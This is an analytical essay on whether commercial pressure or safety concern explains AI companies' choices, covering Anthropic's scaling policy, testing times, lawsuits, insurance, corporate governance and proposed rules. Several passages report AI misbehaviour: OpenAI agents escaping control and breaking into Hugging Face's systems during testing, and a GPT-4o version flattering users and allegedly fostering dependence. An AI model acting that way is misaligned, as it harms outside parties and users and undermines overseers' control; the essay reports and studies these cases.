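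| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which race models predict the most danger. For situations the table doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

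Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to act. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since a RAND report described the highest level of security against theft by governments as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

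Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that promises made by one company no longer made sense given the competition, according to *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a second-hand summary by AI Coachella Valley.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many also expected it to make some effort on safety from then on, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". In *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he also blames the companies for the race itself, because they resisted laws that would have bound everyone.

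Anthropic's statements are strong evidence that rivalry shaped the new rule. The evidence that profit shaped it is partial, because Anthropic may sincerely believe its argument about careless rivals, and that argument would lead to the same rule. Having a security standard that is impossible to meet is a good reason to change the strictest requirements, but it doesn't explain why a promise to delay should depend on whether Anthropic is ahead. Internal estimates of how much revenue a pause would cost would help separate the two motives.

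The change already affects Anthropic, which said in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That threshold is meant to match its definition of a highly capable model. The old rule would have required Anthropic to have the safeguards for that level or stop, whereas its obligation now depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Amodei wrote the same month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise in the table probably doesn't apply. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

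### Shorter testing

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. The critical reading is that the company was rushing to launch before its rivals. OpenAI's framework update from the same month suggests another explanation. By then, companies could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so OpenAI was building automated tests that could keep up and adding slower reviews by experts.

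Shorter reviews miss more flaws unless testing has become fast enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose a team finds half of a model's remaining serious flaws every four weeks. It would find about 98% in 24 weeks, but only 16% in one week. If automation made the team eight times as fast, it would find 75% in a week. It would need to be 24 times as fast to find 98% in a week.

Some safety tests can't be done much faster. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and it says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company then has to either release a model without the results or wait, and waiting puts it at a greater disadvantage when rivals are close.

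Testing less often can also be the more careful choice. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may be true, but the change also helped a company that was under pressure to move quickly.

The evidence that commercial pressure shortened OpenAI's testing is therefore weak. It would be strong if company records showed that testers had asked for more time and managers had refused because of a launch date. OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update that flattered users comes close to this, but the testers' doubts were about the model's behaviour, not a lack of time.

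### An adult version of ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI said it was making progress towards a version of ChatGPT for people over 18, but gave no launch date. Its stated principle was "treating adults like adults", with more choice for users within appropriate safeguards. In most markets, it had also introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18.

Adult content could attract and keep subscribers, particularly people who want a companion. OpenAI announced its progress on adult content in the same notice that retired GPT-4o, alongside promises to improve ChatGPT's personality and reduce "preachy" answers, so it was clearly responding to user requests. But respect for adults' choices would explain the plan just as well as a commercial motive. An age check is consistent with both explanations, because it protects children and makes the product easier to sell.

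A company that dropped such a plan because advertisers or business customers objected would be following its commercial incentives as much as one that launched it to win subscribers. The plan alone is therefore weak evidence of commercial pressure. Records of the revenue OpenAI expected from it would be more useful than knowing whether it went ahead.

### Decisions that cost money

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company gave access to a small group of trusted partners so that they could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploited them. It gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling the model to everyone.

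The restriction also had commercial advantages. It reduced the risk that Anthropic would be blamed for an attack in which criminals used the model, and it gave potential customers an early look at a product that seemed too powerful for general sale. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it also gave up less revenue than it appeared to. Evidence of what made Anthropic widen access to the model would help distinguish the safety explanation from the commercial one. Widening access once partners had repaired their software would support the first, whereas a sudden release after a rival launched something similar would support the second.

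Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, with a $200 million contract at stake. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left plenty of room for surveillance.

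Claude then rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart. Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million, before the cost of serving them. Downloads are free and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so the surge may not have made up for the contract. The refusal may also have reassured business customers and attracted staff. But none of this shows that Anthropic expected these benefits when it refused.

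The dispute was still costing Anthropic money and taking effort in late 2026. A federal court in California ruled in August that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another version by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

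OpenAI has also accepted delays and higher costs for the sake of caution. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

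OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of voluntary caution than the Mythos restriction, because it followed an embarrassing accident. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Another accident could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training, so a company that cared only about profit might well have paused too.

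On 30 November, Anthropic announced what appears to be the most expensive delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, which pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay, but only the second measure affects release, while the first affects training.

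Anthropic also began moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from improving its models to working on safety and security. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve later models. These measures count against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business plans. They are also good evidence that the weaker rule on delays hasn't stopped Anthropic from delaying, although the company now has more freedom to change its mind.

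### Whether commercial interest can explain both

A company that cares only about profit should delay a model when the profit it loses by waiting is less than the extra profit from being trusted plus the expected cost of the accidents, lawsuits and regulation it avoids. This can explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o and Anthropic postponed a model. But the benefits of trust and of avoiding harm are so uncertain that the theory can explain almost any decision after the event.

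Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 10% to its annualised revenue of about $81 billion. A six-week delay would postpone about $930 million in sales. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, shareholders would recover that amount if the delay raised the company's value by 0.06%. Nobody could detect such a small effect among the other reasons a share price moves, so anyone who wants to call the delay selfish can assume it was profitable.

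Amodei's own account makes commercial and safety motives harder to separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that caution can spread through "market-like forces". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, even sincere caution is commercially useful because it helps Anthropic hire.

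He also wants Congress to impose safety requirements and limit the pace of AI development. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability levels, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Either motive could explain both proposals.

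The commercial theory becomes testable if it has to make predictions before a company acts.

| What changes | If profit alone explains caution | If concern about harm also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention fades | Precautions shrink | Precautions stay |
| Customers and investors can't see a precaution | The company spends only what its own accident losses justify | The company spends more than that |
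| Most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders who can't sue | The company does little to prevent it | The company still tries to prevent it |
| A rival launches without safeguards | The company speeds up if it is losing sales | It may hold back, or speed up to keep a careful company in the lead |

The last row is the least useful because, under Anthropic's argument about careless rivals, a sincerely worried company could behave like a selfish one. Precautions that outsiders can't see are more informative, but only someone with access to the company can measure them. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access", so they may be able to compare its spending on hidden and visible precautions.

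Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI made a deal within hours. If both had similar commercial incentives, something else must explain the difference, such as their leaders' values or judgement of the risk. If their incentives differed, anyone who attributes the decisions to commercial pressure should be able to say how, using figures from before the dispute. Anthropic's dependence on business customers might have made trust worth more to it, but large business customers could also have avoided a company in conflict with the government.

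The next possible test is in January, because Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Forecasters could estimate now how much an extension would cost and how much trust it would earn. If they expected an extension to lose money and Anthropic extended the delay anyway, the purely commercial theory would have failed a fair test. Resuming training on schedule would prove little, since Anthropic's safeguards might be ready.

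## What pushes companies towards caution

Customers, courts and regulators can make carelessness expensive, and a company's charter can give someone the power to forgo profit. All four already affect AI companies, but each does little to prevent some kinds of harm.

### Customers who pay for reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to adopt AI gradually, and argue that a poorly controlled system will often make too many mistakes to be worth buying. On this view, making an AI system easier to control also makes it a better product.

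Self-driving cars fit the argument fairly well. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, about a year after one of them hit a pedestrian and dragged her. But California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of that accident, so passengers never had to decide for themselves whether to keep riding.

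Anthropic's prospectus gives the argument some support, because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, many of which can cut their use with little or no notice. Revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to Claude models that people disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI. Trust can also affect sales. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

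These examples show that business customers react to problems they know about, but rare failures are much harder for them to detect. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, its user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A business that runs 1,000 tasks a day could rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand within three days. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take more than eight years, and the seller would have replaced the model long before then.

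Customers also have little reason to pay for precautions that protect somebody else, as with the insurer that saved money by checking fewer claims. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus describes how AI's risks could harm shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, which includes the Dutch tax authority's use of a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people. The families it accused could not switch to a different tax authority.

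Some customers want fewer safeguards. In the Associated Press analysis *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, observes that models from Anthropic and OpenAI have become much more cautious about dangerous questions. She asks whether the companies will reconsider as they face more competition from Chinese models that are likely to answer anything. A bank may prefer a more cautious model, but someone who keeps getting refusals may prefer one with fewer safeguards.

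### What lawsuits can change

Liability makes a company pay for harm that it could otherwise ignore. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm to users. Adding it saves the company money only if the company would otherwise expect to pay for more than a quarter of that harm. The share it expects to pay depends on how many victims sue, how many win or settle, and whether the company has the money.

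As of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to the court records Moen checked for *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026).

| Stage | Cases | What they have established |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025 | Most of the claims could go ahead |
| Settlement | *Garcia* and three other family suits over Character.AI, dismissed in October 2026 | No finding of fault |
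| Allegation | Suits against OpenAI by Florida (June 2026), eight more states (October) and California (November), and by private individuals | Nothing yet |
| Investigation | US Federal Trade Commission, 2026 | Nothing yet |

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas it expressed.

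If other courts adopt that distinction, a family could sue any companion app company over how it built its chatbot without having to show that any particular sentence was unlawful. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true or answered the speech question on full evidence.

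Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour without a verdict. Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while several families were suing it. Pressure from regulators and bad publicity may also have contributed to the decision.

The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had also struggled to earn revenue, so lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Its collapse illustrates that liability is limited by what a company can pay. A start-up with $50 million therefore has no more reason to avoid a $1 billion judgment than a $50 million one.

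OpenAI has far more to lose. The eight states that sued it in October accuse it of claiming that harmful products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and make them dependent. This alleged link between revenue and behaviour is the one for which outsiders have the least evidence. If the cases go far enough that each side must hand over documents, they could produce more evidence of it than any experiment has.

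The state cases may also be easier to win than the private ones. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. A court would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the daughter's life. A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the claims caused a particular injury.

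California's suit against OpenAI concerns harm to another company, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its law against unfair business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in tests, and that the company then withheld details from investigators. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). A win for California would give AI companies a stronger financial reason to prevent harm to people who never bought their products.

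The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order could turn a voluntary promise, such as one of OpenAI's advertising principles, into a legal duty.

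Legal cases about misleading claims can also discourage honesty, because a company that publishes less about its risks gives its opponents less to quote. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Laws against false claims therefore work best alongside rules that require companies to disclose what they know.

### What insurers will cover

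An insurer can turn an uncertain future loss into a yearly bill. If a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, a fair premium is $10 million, plus the insurer's costs and profit. A safeguard that halves the risk would then save the company about $5 million a year, provided the insurer can see that the safeguard works.

Insurers have little experience of AI losses, so some would rather exclude them than guess a price. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy contains one must cover the loss itself if its AI system injures someone, which gives it a reason to supervise the system or seek compensation from the seller. But when these losses are excluded, the business gets no premium discounts to help it judge which precautions are worth their cost.

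Insurance also fails for the largest losses. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders wouldn't fully cover it either, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so if it caused $15 trillion of damage, at least 90% of the loss would fall on other people. The risk of such a disaster therefore affects the company's profit calculation much less than it should.

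### What a public benefit corporation can do

Company charters can let directors choose caution even when it loses money. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

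Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference to Ortutay using Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered other effects of the sale.

But the law lets directors be careful and does little to punish those who aren't. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and courts will generally accept a decision that is informed, disinterested and not plainly irrational. Delaware also requires regular reports on how the company has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts and not their results. He wants a separate "Public Risk Statement"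 that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the legal form can't explain why the two companies responded differently to the Pentagon. Each has added its own arrangements.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's main addition is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who hold a special share that lets them vote on directors but gives them no part of the company's profits. The seven founders together hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so if the founders agree, ordinary investors can't outvote them.

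According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. It doesn't have to be independent, because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, is a member.

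The committee can call an employee vote if it rejects the trust's choice of director, or the trust's attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Suppose the trust wanted to stop a release that the founders supported. It could replace three directors with opponents of the release, but the founders could keep their three. The seventh director would have the deciding vote, and if the trust tried to replace that director, the employees could have the final say. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

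Much therefore depends on what employees want. Many own shares that would fall in value if a profitable model never came out, but some joined because of the company's mission and might side with the trust. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes personal greed a weaker motive, but a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Gadinis describes its power as weaker and says it can't control everyday decisions. If the trust disagrees with the directors, he says, it has to go through the effort of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, says he hasn't seen an explicit rule requiring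 management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The trust's board majority also depends on it filling its four seats. In October 2026 one was empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether, or how easily, shareholders could dissolve it.

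Anthropic expects the balance of power to change as its founders leave. Once most have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so investors will take longer to replace them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company by then, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. In October its four members were Neil Shah (who works in global health), Ben Bernanke (a former central banker), Richard Fontaine (a national security expert) and Christopher Stubbs (a physicist). They may be well placed to resist investors, but would probably need expert help to judge whether a model was dangerous.

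### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI gives its overseers more direct power on paper. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker traces both powers to an agreement that OpenAI made with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025.

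| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses most of the board | The trust, with a check on one seat | The foundation |
| Chooses the other directors | Shareholders, led by the founders | The foundation |
| Decides whether to release a model | No explicit rule that Frazier had seen | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Can overrule that decision | The board, which the trust can partly replace | The foundation's safety committee |
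| Overseers' financial interest | None through the trust's share | The foundation owns 26% of the business |

The foundation's 26% stake gives it a commercial interest. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, the stake would be worth $325 billion, and a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would reduce the foundation's wealth by more than $3 billion. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a foundation director since September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote.

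Directors can be forced to reverse a decision they had the legal power to make if staff are ready to leave, as happened at OpenAI. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concern about safety, so the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model.

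The same could happen at Anthropic, where employees already have a formal vote in one kind of dispute. The documents that created the trust and OpenAI's safety committee are still the best evidence about them. Kreps thinks the real test will come when serving the public benefit becomes costly. Gadinis expects questions from investors and the public to matter as much as a listed company's special voting rules, because Anthropic will have to keep answering those questions.

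### Rules that change the calculation

Rules imposed from outside a company can limit harms that customers overlook and directors feel free to ignore. These rules work best when they remove the specific profit that makes a practice attractive.

| Rule | Incentive it changes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on manipulative design | Profit from holding people who want to leave | Manipulation is hard to define |
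| Companion-chatbot laws | Savings from not protecting vulnerable users | Some people lose access to help |
| Duty of loyalty to users | Profit from designing for engagement at users' expense | The duty is vague and hard to enforce |
| Required outside audits | Savings on precautions that customers can't see | Audits cost small companies most |

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a companion app that hints that it has one more thing to say as a user is leaving. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint kept people for about 80 seconds longer, and it would be hard to prove significant harm from that alone.

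A narrower rule could require a chatbot to let people go once they have said goodbye. Regulators could check this with scripted farewells like those researchers used, and the fines wouldn't need to be large. In the earlier example, the extra time was worth about 20 cents per user per month, so a $1,000 penalty would cancel out the gain even if only one user in 5,000 triggered it each month. But a company could look for another tactic that the rule didn't mention, so lawmakers have to choose between a clear ban that companies can design around and a vague one that covers new tactics.

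California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and mostly sets clear requirements. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law makes it more expensive to neglect vulnerable users but does little to reduce the profit from engagement. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

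The main drawback of such laws is that some users lose access. A company that fears lawsuits may stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, or exclude every user whose age it can't confirm. Among users like those Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, who often had no better option, a refusal would protect some from bad advice but leave others without support. Age checks also require adults to hand over more personal information. Lawmakers could reduce these drawbacks by requiring chatbots to direct people to help without requiring them to end the conversation.

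### A duty of loyalty

Lange, who compares developers to trustees, proposes a broader set of duties. A developer would take them on by building an assistant that appears to act for its users, inviting them to rely on it, and keeping control over how it behaves. Their strength would depend on what the assistant is for, how much personal information it invites users to share, and how long people are meant to use it. The duties would apply to an assistant that remembers months of conversations, even if the company sells it as a general tool.

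The duty of loyalty would require a developer not to put its own interest above its users' when it designs the assistant. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement by how they affect this duty:

- Measures of whether users benefit create no conflict, so a company may train on them freely.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of benefit. Using them becomes disloyal if the company knows they reward something harmful and leaves them uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement.
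- Engagement figures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict, because the company profits when they rise, whether or not users benefit.

A company would have to remove such a conflict if it could. If it couldn't, it would have to keep the conflict from influencing design, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those responsible for training, and by recording the reasons for each decision for independent reviewers to examine. If that also failed, it would have to stop the conflicted activity. If OpenAI had followed these rules in April 2025, people who weren't responsible for how often users returned would have decided whether to release the flattering version of GPT-4o.

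Lange's proposal describes how developers should organise themselves and what they owe their users, but it doesn't include a new right to sue. Companies could still make a profit and consider commercial factors. But Lange acknowledges that it is hard to separate engagement from the goals of training with current methods, so a strict reading of the proposal might stop a company from learning anything from return visits.

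The duties of candour and good faith can also conflict. Lange argues that flattery violates the duty of candour. But a company would also breach the duty of good faith if it made an assistant push back more often purely because it had decided this was better for people who had chosen the old version. OpenAI was in a similar position when it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Lange's remedy is to give users reasons and, where possible, a choice. OpenAI partly did this by offering a friendlier personality setting. A judge would have less guidance on how much flattery a company may offer people who ask for it.

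The best-known objection comes from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who criticised an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as trustees of their users' information. Lange summarises their concerns as conflicts built into the business, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the trustee label would displace stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the duties to long-term assistants and presents them as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This only narrows the problem, because a company could set up the recommended committees and still depend on engagement for its revenue. The duties also protect only users, so they would not help a company attacked by someone else's agent.

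### Required audits

An outside auditor with access to records from thousands of customers could find a fault that any one customer would need years to notice. The auditor could also examine the AI company's internal precautions, such as how staff supervise research agents. If the results were public, a company that skimped on safety work customers can't see would risk losing customers, insurance and lawsuits.

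The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Companies can choose whether to sign it. A legal requirement would also cover companies that refuse, which matters because the least careful companies have the most reason not to sign.

The usual objection to requiring audits is their cost. A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic about half an hour's revenue at its October rate, but it would cost a start-up that earns $20 million a year a quarter of its annual revenue. Audits could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Requiring them only for the most capable models would reduce that problem, but small companion apps can harm users even with modest models, so they would then need a cheaper form of inspection.

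An audit can also give false reassurance. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient and may see only what the company chooses to show it. METR took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic still redacted much of the evidence before the public saw it. Lange wants reviewers to have no commercial tie to the developer, access to its training data and cost estimates, and the authority to publish what they find. Companies would object that rivals could learn from the results. A regulator could settle such disputes by deciding what to redact, instead of leaving that decision to a company that may have something to hide.
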